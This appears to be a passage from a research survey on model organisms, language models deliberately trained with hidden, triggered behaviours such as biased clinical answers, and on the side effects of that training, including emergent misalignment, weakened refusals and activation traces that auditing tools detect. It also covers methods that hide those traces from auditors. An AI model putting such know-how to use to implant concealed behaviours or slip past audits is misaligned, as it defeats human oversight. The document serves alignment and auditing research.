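| Work | *AuditBench* organisms | Trained on the faulty data? |
|---|---|---|
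| Sheshadri and colleagues, March 2026 announcement | Llama, all 56 | Most likely, in the 28 with KTO |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, current version | Llama, all 56 | No |
| Arcadia Alignment, leak count | Qwen3-14B, trained on documents | Possibly, in any with KTO |
| *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours*, screen | 13 Qwen3-14B, transcripts and KTO | Possibly, in all 13 |

The fault probably has little effect on the leak count, since the leaked text comes from the documents, although an overlong response has more room for a mention of PRISM-4. In the screen, an invented user turn could have raised or lowered a judge's score. For instance, the organism that encourages emotional bonds might have written an affectionate reply from its imaginary user. The version of the organisms used is not given for the screen or in Arcadia's note.

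The name *AuditBench* can refer to different sets of models. The announcement mentions copies of the suite made from Qwen3-32B, while the current version of the paper describes copies made from Qwen3-14B. The auditing-agents account on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists 154 models, including at least one for research sandbagging, which is not among the suite's 14 behaviors.

### How common are side effects?

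Each of these percentages is a share of something different, so they are not estimates of how often implants cause side effects.

| Result | Share of what | How the researchers chose the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20.3% with an invented user turn | Audit transcripts | Audits of the original organisms |
| 66.3% with an invented user turn | Single responses | Worst organism, half of the prompts known to cause it |
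| 15.2% with fictional training material | Completions | Qwen organisms trained on documents, no system prompt |
| 44% with faulty reasoning format | Single responses | One Qwen organism |
| 6 of 13 below the required strength | Organisms | Qwen organisms trained with transcripts and KTO |

The difference between transcripts and responses alone can change a rate by more than an order of magnitude. If a fault appears independently in a share r of responses and an audit has k responses, then the share of audits with at least one fault is

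1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If each audit had 30 responses, a fault in 0.75% of responses would affect 20% of audits. The number of responses actually varies and faults tend to cluster on certain prompts, so the true rate per response may differ. Still, a fault found in 20.3% of transcripts could be one that most users would rarely see.

The findings depend just as much on which organisms were checked. Arcadia's sample included personas meant to affect everything a model writes, so it would be surprising if their other scores stayed the same. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their own suite, then looked more closely at three organisms from one type of training. Nobody drew a random sample from all published organisms, and those are already selected, since researchers tend to discard organisms that are obviously broken.

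The results also depend on what the researchers looked for. The judge that read the audit transcripts could flag anything unusual, but only if the investigator's questions had brought it out. Because the system prompt told the organisms that they were PRISM-4, a mention of PRISM-4 wouldn't have looked odd. Arcadia left out that prompt and found the leaks, but its note doesn't mention invented user turns. Part of the difference comes from the models, since the Llama organisms don't have a reasoning format to break. Still, two groups examined organisms from the same suite and found largely different problems, so there are probably others that neither found.

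Organisms from the same suite aren't independent cases either. Up to 28 Llama organisms, half of *AuditBench*, wrote messages from invented users, all because of one mistake in one data pipeline. Together they count as a single case as evidence of how often researchers make such mistakes.

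## Explanations of why narrow training spreads

A language model uses the same parameters for every input, so training that changes its answer to one prompt can change its answers to others. This explains why side effects are possible, but not how large they will be or which inputs they will affect. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations, some of which apply to any trained behavior, while others concern harmful characters or refusals.

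### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning must change a model's outputs elsewhere by at least a certain amount. Let θ₀ be the parameters before fine-tuning, θ₁ the parameters afterwards, and f the model's output. Spillover is half the average squared change in output over the inputs x that the training wasn't meant to affect:

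spillover = ½ E‖f(x; θ₁) − f(x; θ₀)‖².

If the parameters change by a small amount Δ, the output on x changes by about J(x)Δ. The matrix J(x), called the Jacobian, records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. Gradient descent on a few examples moves the parameters almost entirely in directions that affect those examples, so spillover depends on how much the same directions affect other inputs. The overlap γ measures this:

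γ² = min E‖J(x)v‖²,

where the minimum is over all directions v of length one that the training examples make available. The main result is that

spillover ≥ c(γ‖r‖/σ)².

Here r is the vector of gaps between the original outputs and the training targets, σ is the largest change in the training outputs that a unit-length parameter change can produce, and c is a constant. To close the gaps, the parameters must move by at least about ‖r‖/σ. Nearly all of this movement is in the available directions, and each unit of it changes the off-target outputs by a root mean square of at least γ.

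In the invented teacher example, suppose a model's tendency to praise is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for every prompt and x₂ is 1 only if the user is a teacher. The researchers train the model on teacher prompts to raise this score by 1. Both features are present in these prompts, so gradient descent raises each weight by 0.5. The score for prompts from nurses, which have only the first feature, then rises by 0.5, and the spillover is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. Here γ² = ½, ‖r‖ = 1 and σ² = 2, so with c = ½ the bound is also 0.125.

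If the training data also include a nurse prompt whose score should stay the same, the only solution is to leave w₁ unchanged and raise w₂ by 1. The spillover to nurses disappears and the overlap γ falls to zero, because training can now move in a direction that doesn't affect nurses.

The proof assumes squared error, whereas language models are usually trained on the log probability of each token. It also assumes that the model fits a small number of examples almost perfectly while its parameters move so little that the Jacobian hardly changes. Because γ depends on the least disruptive available direction, adding examples can only lower it. Model organisms are usually trained on thousands of examples, so the guaranteed minimum spillover could be close to zero even if the actual spillover is large.

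Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory only on small artificial models. They changed the labels of 32 examples from one population and measured the effect on another. As the two populations went from sharing no directions to sharing all of them, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in a linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in a small attention model. Penalizing parameter movement reduced it, but high overlap still produced large spillover.

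They also found that spillover could grow as the second population moved farther from the training examples, so distance alone doesn't protect other inputs. But they created the distance by making the inputs larger, which automatically produces larger changes in output in a linear model.

### Features that all prompts share

In the teacher example, praise spreads to nurses through the feature that every prompt has. The piggyback hypothesis, proposed in June 2026, is that language models behave similarly, with features shared by all prompts carrying the trained behavior into other domains. The markers that a chat template puts around each message are an obvious candidate. If the hypothesis is right, penalizing changes tied to such shared tokens during training should push the model to rely on features specific to the intended domain.

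*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on risky financial advice or insecure code. The researchers compared the models' internal activations on prompts before and after training. They could largely reconstruct the shift in activations at the last token of a test prompt from the main directions of the shifts on training prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9.

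The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts in the original model, the more similar their shifts were after training. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. In the final layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. These results support the idea that shared representations carry changes between prompts, but they don't measure how often the model misbehaves or show which shared features are responsible.

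### The cost of learning an exception

Another argument is that "do this only here" is harder to learn than "do this" because the model has to represent the condition as well as the behavior. Unless the data include negative examples, which the general rule gets wrong, training does not favor the more complicated rule.

In the teacher example, the change that spills over to nurses has a squared size of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Raising the score by the same amount for teachers alone requires a change of squared size 1, which is twice as large.

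*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, by Soligo and colleagues, found that models reach the general solution more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues cite this work and looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. In tests with at least 200 questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 better on alignment than a run with higher training loss. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding, but changing the schedule is a mild intervention and may not lead to a very different solution.

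Lamerton and Roger's political organisms provide more direct evidence, since removing the negative examples from the training data greatly increased misfires. But the general rule isn't always easier to learn than the narrow one. Some models learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, so how easy a rule is to learn must also depend on what the model has already learned.

### Characters the model already knows

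According to the persona account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and training on narrow harmful data strengthens one that also behaves badly in other situations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters in four open models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that researchers can often interpret. Misalignment training amplified features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to the assistant's identity.

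Strengthening individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting these features in misaligned models brought the rate close to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on identical responses after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and extracted the main directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up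 to 45.4% of the time.

However, removing the directions also eliminated the bad advice that the training was meant to teach. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing a bad adviser at all, so it doesn't show that one can separate the narrow behavior from the broad character. Waiting until after training to remove the directions cut misalignment by about a third, so other parts of the model may also produce misalignment by that point.

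Nadaf also considers why training would strengthen a character. The model may treat bad answers as evidence about what kind of author wrote them, or the spread may be a by-product of updates that happen to help with the training task. The evidence for the first explanation is weak, at least in this model. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code framed as educational did, as that explanation predicts. But ordinary chat data pushed it harder than insecure code did. After 375 steps, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for the insecure-code models.

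If training can strengthen a bad character, it should also be able to strengthen a good one. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model with no refusal training to respond safely to requests involving harassment or illegal acts. The model also became safer in categories left out of the training data. Any explanation based on shared parameters could account for this. Models trained on consequentialist answers also agreed more with consequentialist than with deontological beliefs, a result more specific to personas.

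Training may also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave questionnaires to models while they played different characters. After harmful training, their answers moved towards the ends of the scale. This damage could occur alongside a shift towards a malicious character, and a generally more malicious tone wouldn't show which had happened.

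### A test with LoRA ranks

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that a small adapter spreads misalignment because it lacks the capacity to build a new skill, and amplifying an existing character that would write insecure code is easier. If so, misalignment should be low at very low ranks, where the adapter can learn little, rise at intermediate ranks, and fall at higher ranks, where the adapter can learn the coding behavior separately.

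Cundy, at the research organization FAR.AI, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure-code data at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. The loss on new insecure-code examples fell steadily as rank increased. Average misalignment rose until a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

The result is fragile, though. The misalignment rate was only around 2%, and two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck, accounted for most of the effect. Some other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which limited capacity alone can't explain. Models at higher ranks answered in code more often. The judge tended to rate those answers as incoherent, and incoherent answers didn't count as misaligned.

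Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a different pattern in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| LoRA rank | Broadly misaligned answers after insecure-code training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Both experiments found less misalignment at high ranks, but only Cundy's found that misalignment increased with rank among the low ranks. Cundy's smallest adapters may have trained too little to cause misalignment, since Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 adapter learned nothing at a lower learning rate and caused no extra misalignment. The experiments also used different models, and each rank in the table has only one training run. In the 7B and 14B models, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

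Limited capacity also doesn't explain the misalignment caused by other data. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the parameters, insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment, but bad medical advice caused it in about 22% of answers. They suggest that bad medical advice is closer to the model's existing harmful character, so training on it produces that character even with plenty of capacity. They arrived at this explanation partly after the fact, because their direct measure of distance distinguished the datasets poorly.

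Another experiment tested whether the size of the update matters by penalizing parameter movement during full training on insecure code. Broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or less, but the insecure coding also disappeared. In the artificial models of Awasthi and colleagues, small updates still had off-target effects. Together, these results suggest that the direction of an update matters more than its size.

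### Why refusals may be especially fragile

Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. This data needn't resemble a bad character, so the effect may need a separate explanation. A common explanation is that a few unusual examples push parameters in directions that conflict with refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this with three sets of 100 harmless examples, chosen for high conflict, for low conflict, or without regard to conflict. All three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree, so high-conflict examples aren't necessary for the effect.

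The paper instead locates the problem in the last layers. After harmless training, the signal for refusing still rose inside the model, but the signal for complying became stronger. LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals, but it helped less on larger datasets. That may help explain why Pandey and colleagues found so little change after training LoRA adapters on harmless data.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show mathematically how training could damage refusals even if its first steps avoid them. They assume that refusals depend on a small set of parameter directions and that training initially barely touches these directions. But the path of training can curve. If κ measures how strongly it bends towards the sensitive directions, movement along them after time t is at least proportional to κt². The damage grows with the square of that movement,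 multiplied by λ, the sensitivity of refusals to it:

damage ≥ cλ(κt²)² = cλκ²t⁴.

Here c is again a constant. If the damage follows this bound, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The result applies only early in training, and the main proof assumes that the original model already behaves exactly as its developers want.

### Predictions for model organisms

Most of these explanations come from work on broad misalignment or lost refusals. The table applies them to the side effects of conditional organisms, and several of its predictions are extrapolations.

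| Explanation | Misfires | Inverted responses | Refusals | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover theory | Larger changes on inputs that use the same parameter directions | Possible, since only the size of a change has a bound | Could rise or fall | Size of spillover tested in small artificial models |
| Shared prompt features | More on prompts that share features with the training data | Not expected | Refusing or complying spreads to similar prompts | Similar activation shifts; keyword tests of refusals |
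| Cost of an exception | Common without negative examples | Not expected | Selective refusal needs examples of both answers | Misfires tested with and without negative examples |
| Existing characters | Appear where the same character would act that way | Possible if the character has an opposite side | Fall with a reckless character, rise with a cautious one | Steering tests; spread of safe behavior; Terminator experiment |
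| Fragile refusals | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Fall even after harmless training | Loss after harmless training tested in several model families |

The teacher example shows why the spillover theory can't rule out inversions. If a prompt had a value of −3 for the second feature, its score would change by 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, the opposite of the trained change. Spillover squares the change, so a fall of 1 counts the same as a rise of 1.

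Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7B model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the harmful character. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. The model probably learned to counteract the push, then overshot when the researchers removed it. Nadaf's intervention removed the relevant directions instead and had the opposite result. An attempt to block a side effect may therefore worsen it, depending on the method.

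Several explanations fit the same findings. When training on negative examples reduces misfires, the data could have reduced overlap, made shared features less useful, or penalized the general rule. In the teacher example, these are three descriptions of the same change in two weights. The persona account is also compatible with the spillover theory, since insecure code and malicious advice could depend on the same directions because of a character.

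Researchers could test whether shared features have their own effect by varying the chat template while keeping the triggers and negative examples fixed. If the behavior depends on template tokens, misfires should fall when the test uses a different template, even if the topics stay the same. Researchers would also need to check the activation rate, because a new template could weaken the target behavior everywhere.

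For refusals, the timing of the damage could help distinguish between two explanations. If training directly affects the sensitive directions from the start, early movement along them grows in proportion to training time, and doubling that time multiplies the damage by about four. Under Springer and colleagues' mechanism, doubling it would multiply the damage by 16. Measuring the probability of refusal at several early points would be a better test than counting refusals, since the probability can fall a long way before the model first complies.

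## Comparisons of training methods

In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the more training changed the intended trait, the more it changed other traits. A training method can therefore cause fewer side effects just because it implants the behavior weakly. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing only organisms that show the target behavior strongly enough.

### Three clinical biases

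The three model organisms are LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different bias when answering multiple-choice medical questions. One favors a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another favors aggressive treatment when the patient is 19, 23 or 28 years old, and the third favors a low dose or a mild drug when the patient is Asian.

For each bias, Wang and colleagues tested the organisms on 50 triggered and 50 untriggered questions based on public medical exams. They added race to the patient descriptions because exam questions rarely mention it. They also added an arthritis option to many of the gender-bias questions.

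The biased answer is sometimes medically correct, since some young patients do need aggressive treatment. The training data had 1,500 triggered and 500 untriggered questions per bias, and the researchers made the biased answer correct in half of the triggered questions. If it had always been correct, the model could have answered well without learning the bias. Training the model to give only wrong answers to triggered questions would have reduced its medical accuracy more.

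They then trained organisms with many combinations of method, learning rate, training length and random seed, and kept those that met two thresholds.

| Bias | Base model picks biased answer (triggered / untriggered) | Required activation rate | Highest misfire rate allowed | Organisms that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 29.6% / 22.8% | 60% | 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Race | 25.6% / 24.4% | 60% | 30% | 61 of 162 |
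| Gender | 4.4% / 2.4% | 75% | 5% | 59 of 162 |

The 30% misfire limit is stricter than it looks, because the base model already picks the biased answer on almost a quarter of the untriggered age and race questions. However, with 50 questions, a measured activation rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 72%, so some organisms probably passed the filter by luck.

### SFT against DPO

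In the SFT version, the model learned to reproduce the biased answer on triggered questions and the normal answer on untriggered ones. In the DPO version, it learned to prefer that answer to the other in each case. The training answers contained no reasoning, so any change in how an organism reasons is a side effect.

Wang and colleagues measured medical accuracy on 100 general questions and divided it by the base model's accuracy.

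| Bias | Medical accuracy kept, SFT | Medical accuracy kept, DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74.1% | 87.5% | 0.134 |
| Race | 89.1% | 98.8% | 0.097 |
| Gender | 79.1% | 96.0% | 0.169 |

DPO also preserved slightly more general knowledge, by 0.015 to 0.032 on the same scale.

The researchers trained these organisms with DPO plus a term that, like SFT, directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Without that term, average activation fell from 63% to 17% for the age bias and from 65% to 17% for the race bias, and many answers were unusable. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO can make both answers less likely. SFT also used learning rates up to ten times as high as DPO's. Each method worked best in its own range of learning rates, so the comparison is useful to someone building model organisms, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the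 training objective.

Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage when they used DPO to retrain 80 organisms from Pando, a published suite. Each Pando organism is a version of Gemma-2-2B that answers yes or no to car-purchase questions according to a hidden rule, such as buying only cars from 2010 or earlier. Pando's creators used SFT on 100,000 examples. Wang and colleagues kept the same rules and required at least 95% accuracy on them.

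They also measured how natural the organisms' reasoning was. A judge model saw solutions to school math problems from the organism and the base model, then guessed which of the two had written a new solution. The score is

naturalness = 2(1 − judge's accuracy),

up to a maximum of 1. If the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance, the organism scores 1. If the judge is always right, it scores 0.

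| Measure, relative to the base model | Original SFT organisms | DPO retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 85.7% | About 94% |
| Reasoning naturalness | 46.7% | About 88% |

The original organisms' chat quality fell as rules became more complicated, from 89.6% for rules with one condition to 79.6% for the deepest ones. DPO reduced this loss but needed more tuning. The default settings worked for all 20 of the simplest rules but only 7 of the 20 deepest, and the other 13 required a search for settings that worked.

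The comparison also included 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' suite, which give longer answers and have different target behaviors. After adjusting for differences between behaviors, a randomly chosen DPO organism had better chat quality than a randomly chosen SFT organism 88% of the time. Some of that gap comes from SFT organisms with general data mixed into their training. Without mixing, DPO still scored higher for all three behaviors, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

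None of these tests counted refusals. Vennemeyer and colleagues found no clear advantage for DPO in resisting jailbreaks, so a method that preserves medical accuracy may not preserve refusals. DPO also needs a rejected answer for every example. Rejected answers are easy to supply for multiple-choice questions but harder for a behavior like subtle flattery, where the two answers should differ only in the flattery.

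### Merging back toward the base model

A builder can also reduce side effects after training, by taking a weighted average of the trained model and the base model:

W = (1 − q)W_base + qW_trained.

Merging multiplies the change that training made to the base model's weights by a factor q. At q = 1 the result is the trained organism, and at q = 0 it is the base model. With a LoRA adapter, a layer computes Wx + qBAx. Merging requires no further training.

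Wang and colleagues followed one DPO organism with the age bias as they lowered q. Its activation rate was 72% before merging and 74% to 76% as q fell to 0.8, with no change in misfires. At 0.6 and below, activation fell under the required 60%. Over the whole range of q, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's and reasoning naturalness rose from 0.91 to 1, but an organism that keeps its bias gets only part of that improvement.

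One reason the behavior could survive a smaller update is that choosing an answer depends on a threshold. Suppose the base model scores the biased answer 2 points below its usual choice, and the adapter raises it by 5 points. The biased answer then leads by 3. If the effect of the adapter shrinks in proportion to q, the lead is 5q − 2, which is still 2 at q = 0.8 and reaches zero only at q = 0.4. Side effects that vary smoothly with the size of the update would already have shrunk by a fifth at q = 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

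Merging helped most when medical accuracy had dropped. Among organisms that passed the filter, merging raised average medical accuracy from 87.5% to 92.1% for the age bias but lowered it from 98.8% to 98.0% for the race bias. Merging also left a larger share of organisms too weak to pass. Only 58 of 315 merged versions met the thresholds, compared with 34 of 72 DPO organisms before merging. The main drawback is therefore the need to test many versions to find a good value of q.

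Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, found that merging can reduce broad misalignment more than the narrow behavior that caused it. They averaged the adapters of organisms trained on bad medical or risky financial advice with an unrelated, harmless adapter. When the harmless adapter had 40% of the weight, the medical organism based on Qwen2.5-14B kept 37% of its bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. In 28 comparisons across four organisms and seven weights, significantly more of the narrow behavior than of the broad misalignment remained in 22, and significantly less in none. The effect was in the same direction in a control that only scaled down the adapter, as in merging toward the base model.

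This helps a builder who wants a narrow organism, but the gain is limited because the weight that removed nine tenths of the broad misalignment also removed almost two thirds of the target behavior. Zhou and Rodolà also warn that auditors might find no broad misalignment in a merged model and wrongly conclude that the narrow harm is gone too.

The effect of merging also depends on the partner. When both adapters had the same broad misalignment, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of it. Merging in a 10% share of a strongly aligned adapter at its natural scale removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment. Merging with the base model is more predictable because it only shrinks the existing change.

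### Mixing in ordinary data

Researchers disagree about whether to add ordinary data to a model organism's training set. Minder, Dumas and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible without losing the target behavior (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They found that narrow training leaves signs of its topic in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. They suspect that the model overfits to what all the training examples have in common. For example, if every document is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by representing baking in its activations all the time.

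The remedy was tested on organisms that had learned false facts from 40,000 synthetic documents, with as many as 80,000 passages of ordinary web text added to the training data. Even 4,000 passages greatly reduced the traces left by training. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, an auditing agent that used the traces could no longer reliably identify even the general topic of the false facts. But the added text also made the models learn the false facts less well. This loss was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount of web text was enough to reduce the traces to the level of ordinary models.

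Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason for it. They trained versions of their clinical organisms on equal amounts of bias data and general chat data, and reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons.

| Bias and method | Change in reasoning naturalness | Change in medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Age, SFT | −0.146 | −0.029 |
| Race, SFT | −0.155 | −0.033 |
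| Gender, SFT | −0.157 | +0.166 |
| Age, DPO | −0.086 | +0.060 |
| Race, DPO | −0.066 | +0.010 |
| Gender, DPO | −0.028 | +0.017 |

The organisms picked up the style of the chat data. Many answers in that data contained bulleted lists, and the share of math solutions with such lists rose from 1.5% in the base model to 11.1% in the mixed DPO organisms. Using a different chat dataset with terser answers halved the number of lines per solution. Models trained only on the chat data had similarly unnatural reasoning, which is good evidence that the chat data caused the change.

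But the same table shows that, with DPO, mixing improved medical accuracy for all three biases, a benefit that gets little weight in the recommendation. A builder who needs a competent medical model might reasonably accept a few more bulleted lists, but someone testing an auditing method that reads the model's reasoning might not.

The two groups also worked with different organisms. Minder and colleagues' organisms started with strong activation traces, whereas the clinical organisms had almost none, so mixing had little to remove. Minder and colleagues also mixed in web text rather than chat data. Wang and colleagues have some evidence on web text from three Pando organisms trained with it. The chat quality of these organisms was 37% to 38% below the base model's, compared with 10% to 15% for unmixed SFT organisms with equally complicated rules. The judge recognized their reasoning at least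 96% of the time. However, three organisms is a small sample, and the unmixed Pando organisms, like the clinical ones, had few activation traces.

Some of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms did have traces, and mixing reduced them in some cases. In the Italian-food organism trained on documents, the share of decoded tokens related to the behavior fell from 4.6% to 0.3%. In the cake-baking organism trained on documents, which had the strongest traces, the share rose from 22.5% to 25.2%. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing reduced traces in organisms with false beliefs about cake baking. The type of data, the amount or the model could explain the difference, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

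One way to avoid copying another style is to mix in the base model's own answers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, did this while training Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They also tried choosing examples that misaligned models find much more surprising than an aligned model does. Their score for an example is

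s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss of several misaligned models on the answer, L_aligned is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. They removed refusals from the selected data because these made the trained model less coherent.

In each case, the added examples amounted to 5% of the harmful data. The table gives averages over the four datasets, along with results for a penalty on divergence from the base model. Narrow misalignment is the behavior the data teaches directly, such as giving bad medical advice.

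| Method | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers to general questions | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Random chat examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Base model's own answers | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| Selected chat examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |

All three kinds of mixing removed most of the broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behavior. Selecting examples takes more work because the builder first needs misaligned models to score them with. Each result comes from one run per dataset. The tests didn't systematically include cues from the training data, so the models may still be misaligned when those cues are present, as Dubiński and colleagues found after mixing. Nobody has tested whether using the base model's own answers would also preserve the reasoning style that Wang and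 colleagues measured.

### Penalties for divergence

A divergence penalty makes the training loss higher when the organism's next-token probabilities differ from the base model's:

loss = L_SFT + λ · KL(organism, base model).

Kaczér and colleagues penalized divergence from the base model with λ = 0.1, computing the penalty on the training data itself. This gave far more coherent answers than any kind of mixing did, but it also cut narrow misalignment, the target behavior, by almost half. The model has to diverge from the base model to learn that behavior, so penalizing divergence on examples of it directly opposes the training.

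The conflict was clearest in a task where arithmetic symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language it had probably seen little of. The penalty may therefore interfere most when the base model already tends strongly to answer differently, which is common for the odd behaviors that researchers implant.

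Wang and colleagues tested whether DPO's built-in tendency to stay near the base model could explain its advantage. They added a penalty for moving away from the base model to SFT and repeated part of the clinical experiment. Medical accuracy changed by +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 for the three biases, compared with gains of about 0.09 to 0.12 from DPO. For each of the age and race biases, three organisms passed the filter with the penalty and one passed without it. With so few organisms, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy, and the researchers tried only one penalty strength.

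The penalty also applied only to the short answers in the training data, so it could do little to preserve the model's other behavior. Lamerton and Roger's penalty kept their political organisms close to the base model on ordinary chats. For a conditional organism, it makes sense to apply the penalty to untriggered inputs, where the organism should match its base model. This takes extra computation and protects behavior only on the kinds of input the builder includes.

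### Optimizer choice

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, can have a large effect on side effects, though builders rarely consider it. *Optimiser Choice Can Amplify or Suppress Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), by Patrick Leask, Lev McKinney and a lead researcher who posts on LessWrong as Jason, compares four optimizers across four sizes of Qwen3, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes. The rate of broad misalignment varied sevenfold between optimizers. It was lowest with Muon and highest with Lion, with Adam, a standard choice, in between.

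Lower training loss generally came with more misalignment, so an optimizer could look safer just by learning less. But misalignment still differed clearly between optimizers at the same loss. Learning rate and batch size seemed to affect misalignment only through the final loss. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning rate schedules and found none that gave better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

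The explanation that Jason and colleagues propose concerns the shape of the update. An adapter's change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple changes in separate directions,

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each σ is the size of the change in one direction. Adam and Lion put most of the change into a few directions, while Muon spreads it almost evenly. To test whether this matters, the researchers penalized uneven sizes during training. Misalignment fell substantially for Adam and Lion with almost no increase in training loss, and it disappeared entirely when they trained on insecure code with Adam.

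The shape of the update can't be the whole explanation. Even with the penalty, Lion caused much more misalignment than Muon. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer in the study, concentrated its updates the most, but the penalty made its misalignment worse. The SGD runs also ended with much higher losses, so they are hard to compare with the others.

Switching to Muon or adding the penalty raises training loss only slightly, and both are easy to try on an organism. But the study measured broad misalignment after SFT on harmful data, not misfires, refusals or chat quality, and the researchers list how optimizers affect general ability as an open question. Equal training loss doesn't guarantee equally strong behavior on new triggered inputs, so a builder who changes the optimizer would have to measure the activation rate again.

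## How side effects alter findings about auditing and interpretability

Side effects can distort a test of an auditing method in several ways. For example, the invented organism that lavishes praise on teachers might also repeat its training documents about a model that flatters teachers. A tool could then pass the test by finding the leaked text, but it might find nothing in a model that has the same behavior and doesn't leak.

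Damage from training can also hide a behavior. If a model organism can no longer explain its answers, an auditor who asks why it praised an essay learns nothing, and questioning the model looks useless even though the method is sound.

Researchers can also mistake an effect of the training for an effect of the implanted behavior. If an organism trained to show favoritism refuses more requests than its base model, they might conclude that favoritism makes models cautious, when any fine-tuning of similar length would have had the same effect. Researchers could easily make this mistake with the *AuditBench* organism that defers to users, because its faulty reasoning probably came from its chat template rather than from the deference.

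### Traces of the training data

The work behind *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows how a tool can succeed by picking up a by-product of training. Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its base model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the implanted behavior. At the middle layer, they subtracted the base model's activations from the organism's and averaged the result over all passages, separately for each of the first five token positions:

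dⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the organism − hⱼ in the base model),

where hⱼ is the vector of activations at position j. If an organism differed from its base model only when the trigger was present, this average would be close to zero.

They used three techniques to turn the average into readable text. A language model normally converts the activations of its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The first technique, the logit lens, applies the same conversion to other activations, here the average difference, and returns the highest-scoring tokens. The second, Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, then records which word comes out. The third, steering, adds a multiple of the average to the organism's activations while it answers an unrelated request, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

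For a model trained to love cats, the ten most likely tokens from Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and a joke generated with steering contained the phrase "a cozy cat coffee". Across the kinds of model organism, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope tokens related to the training topic.

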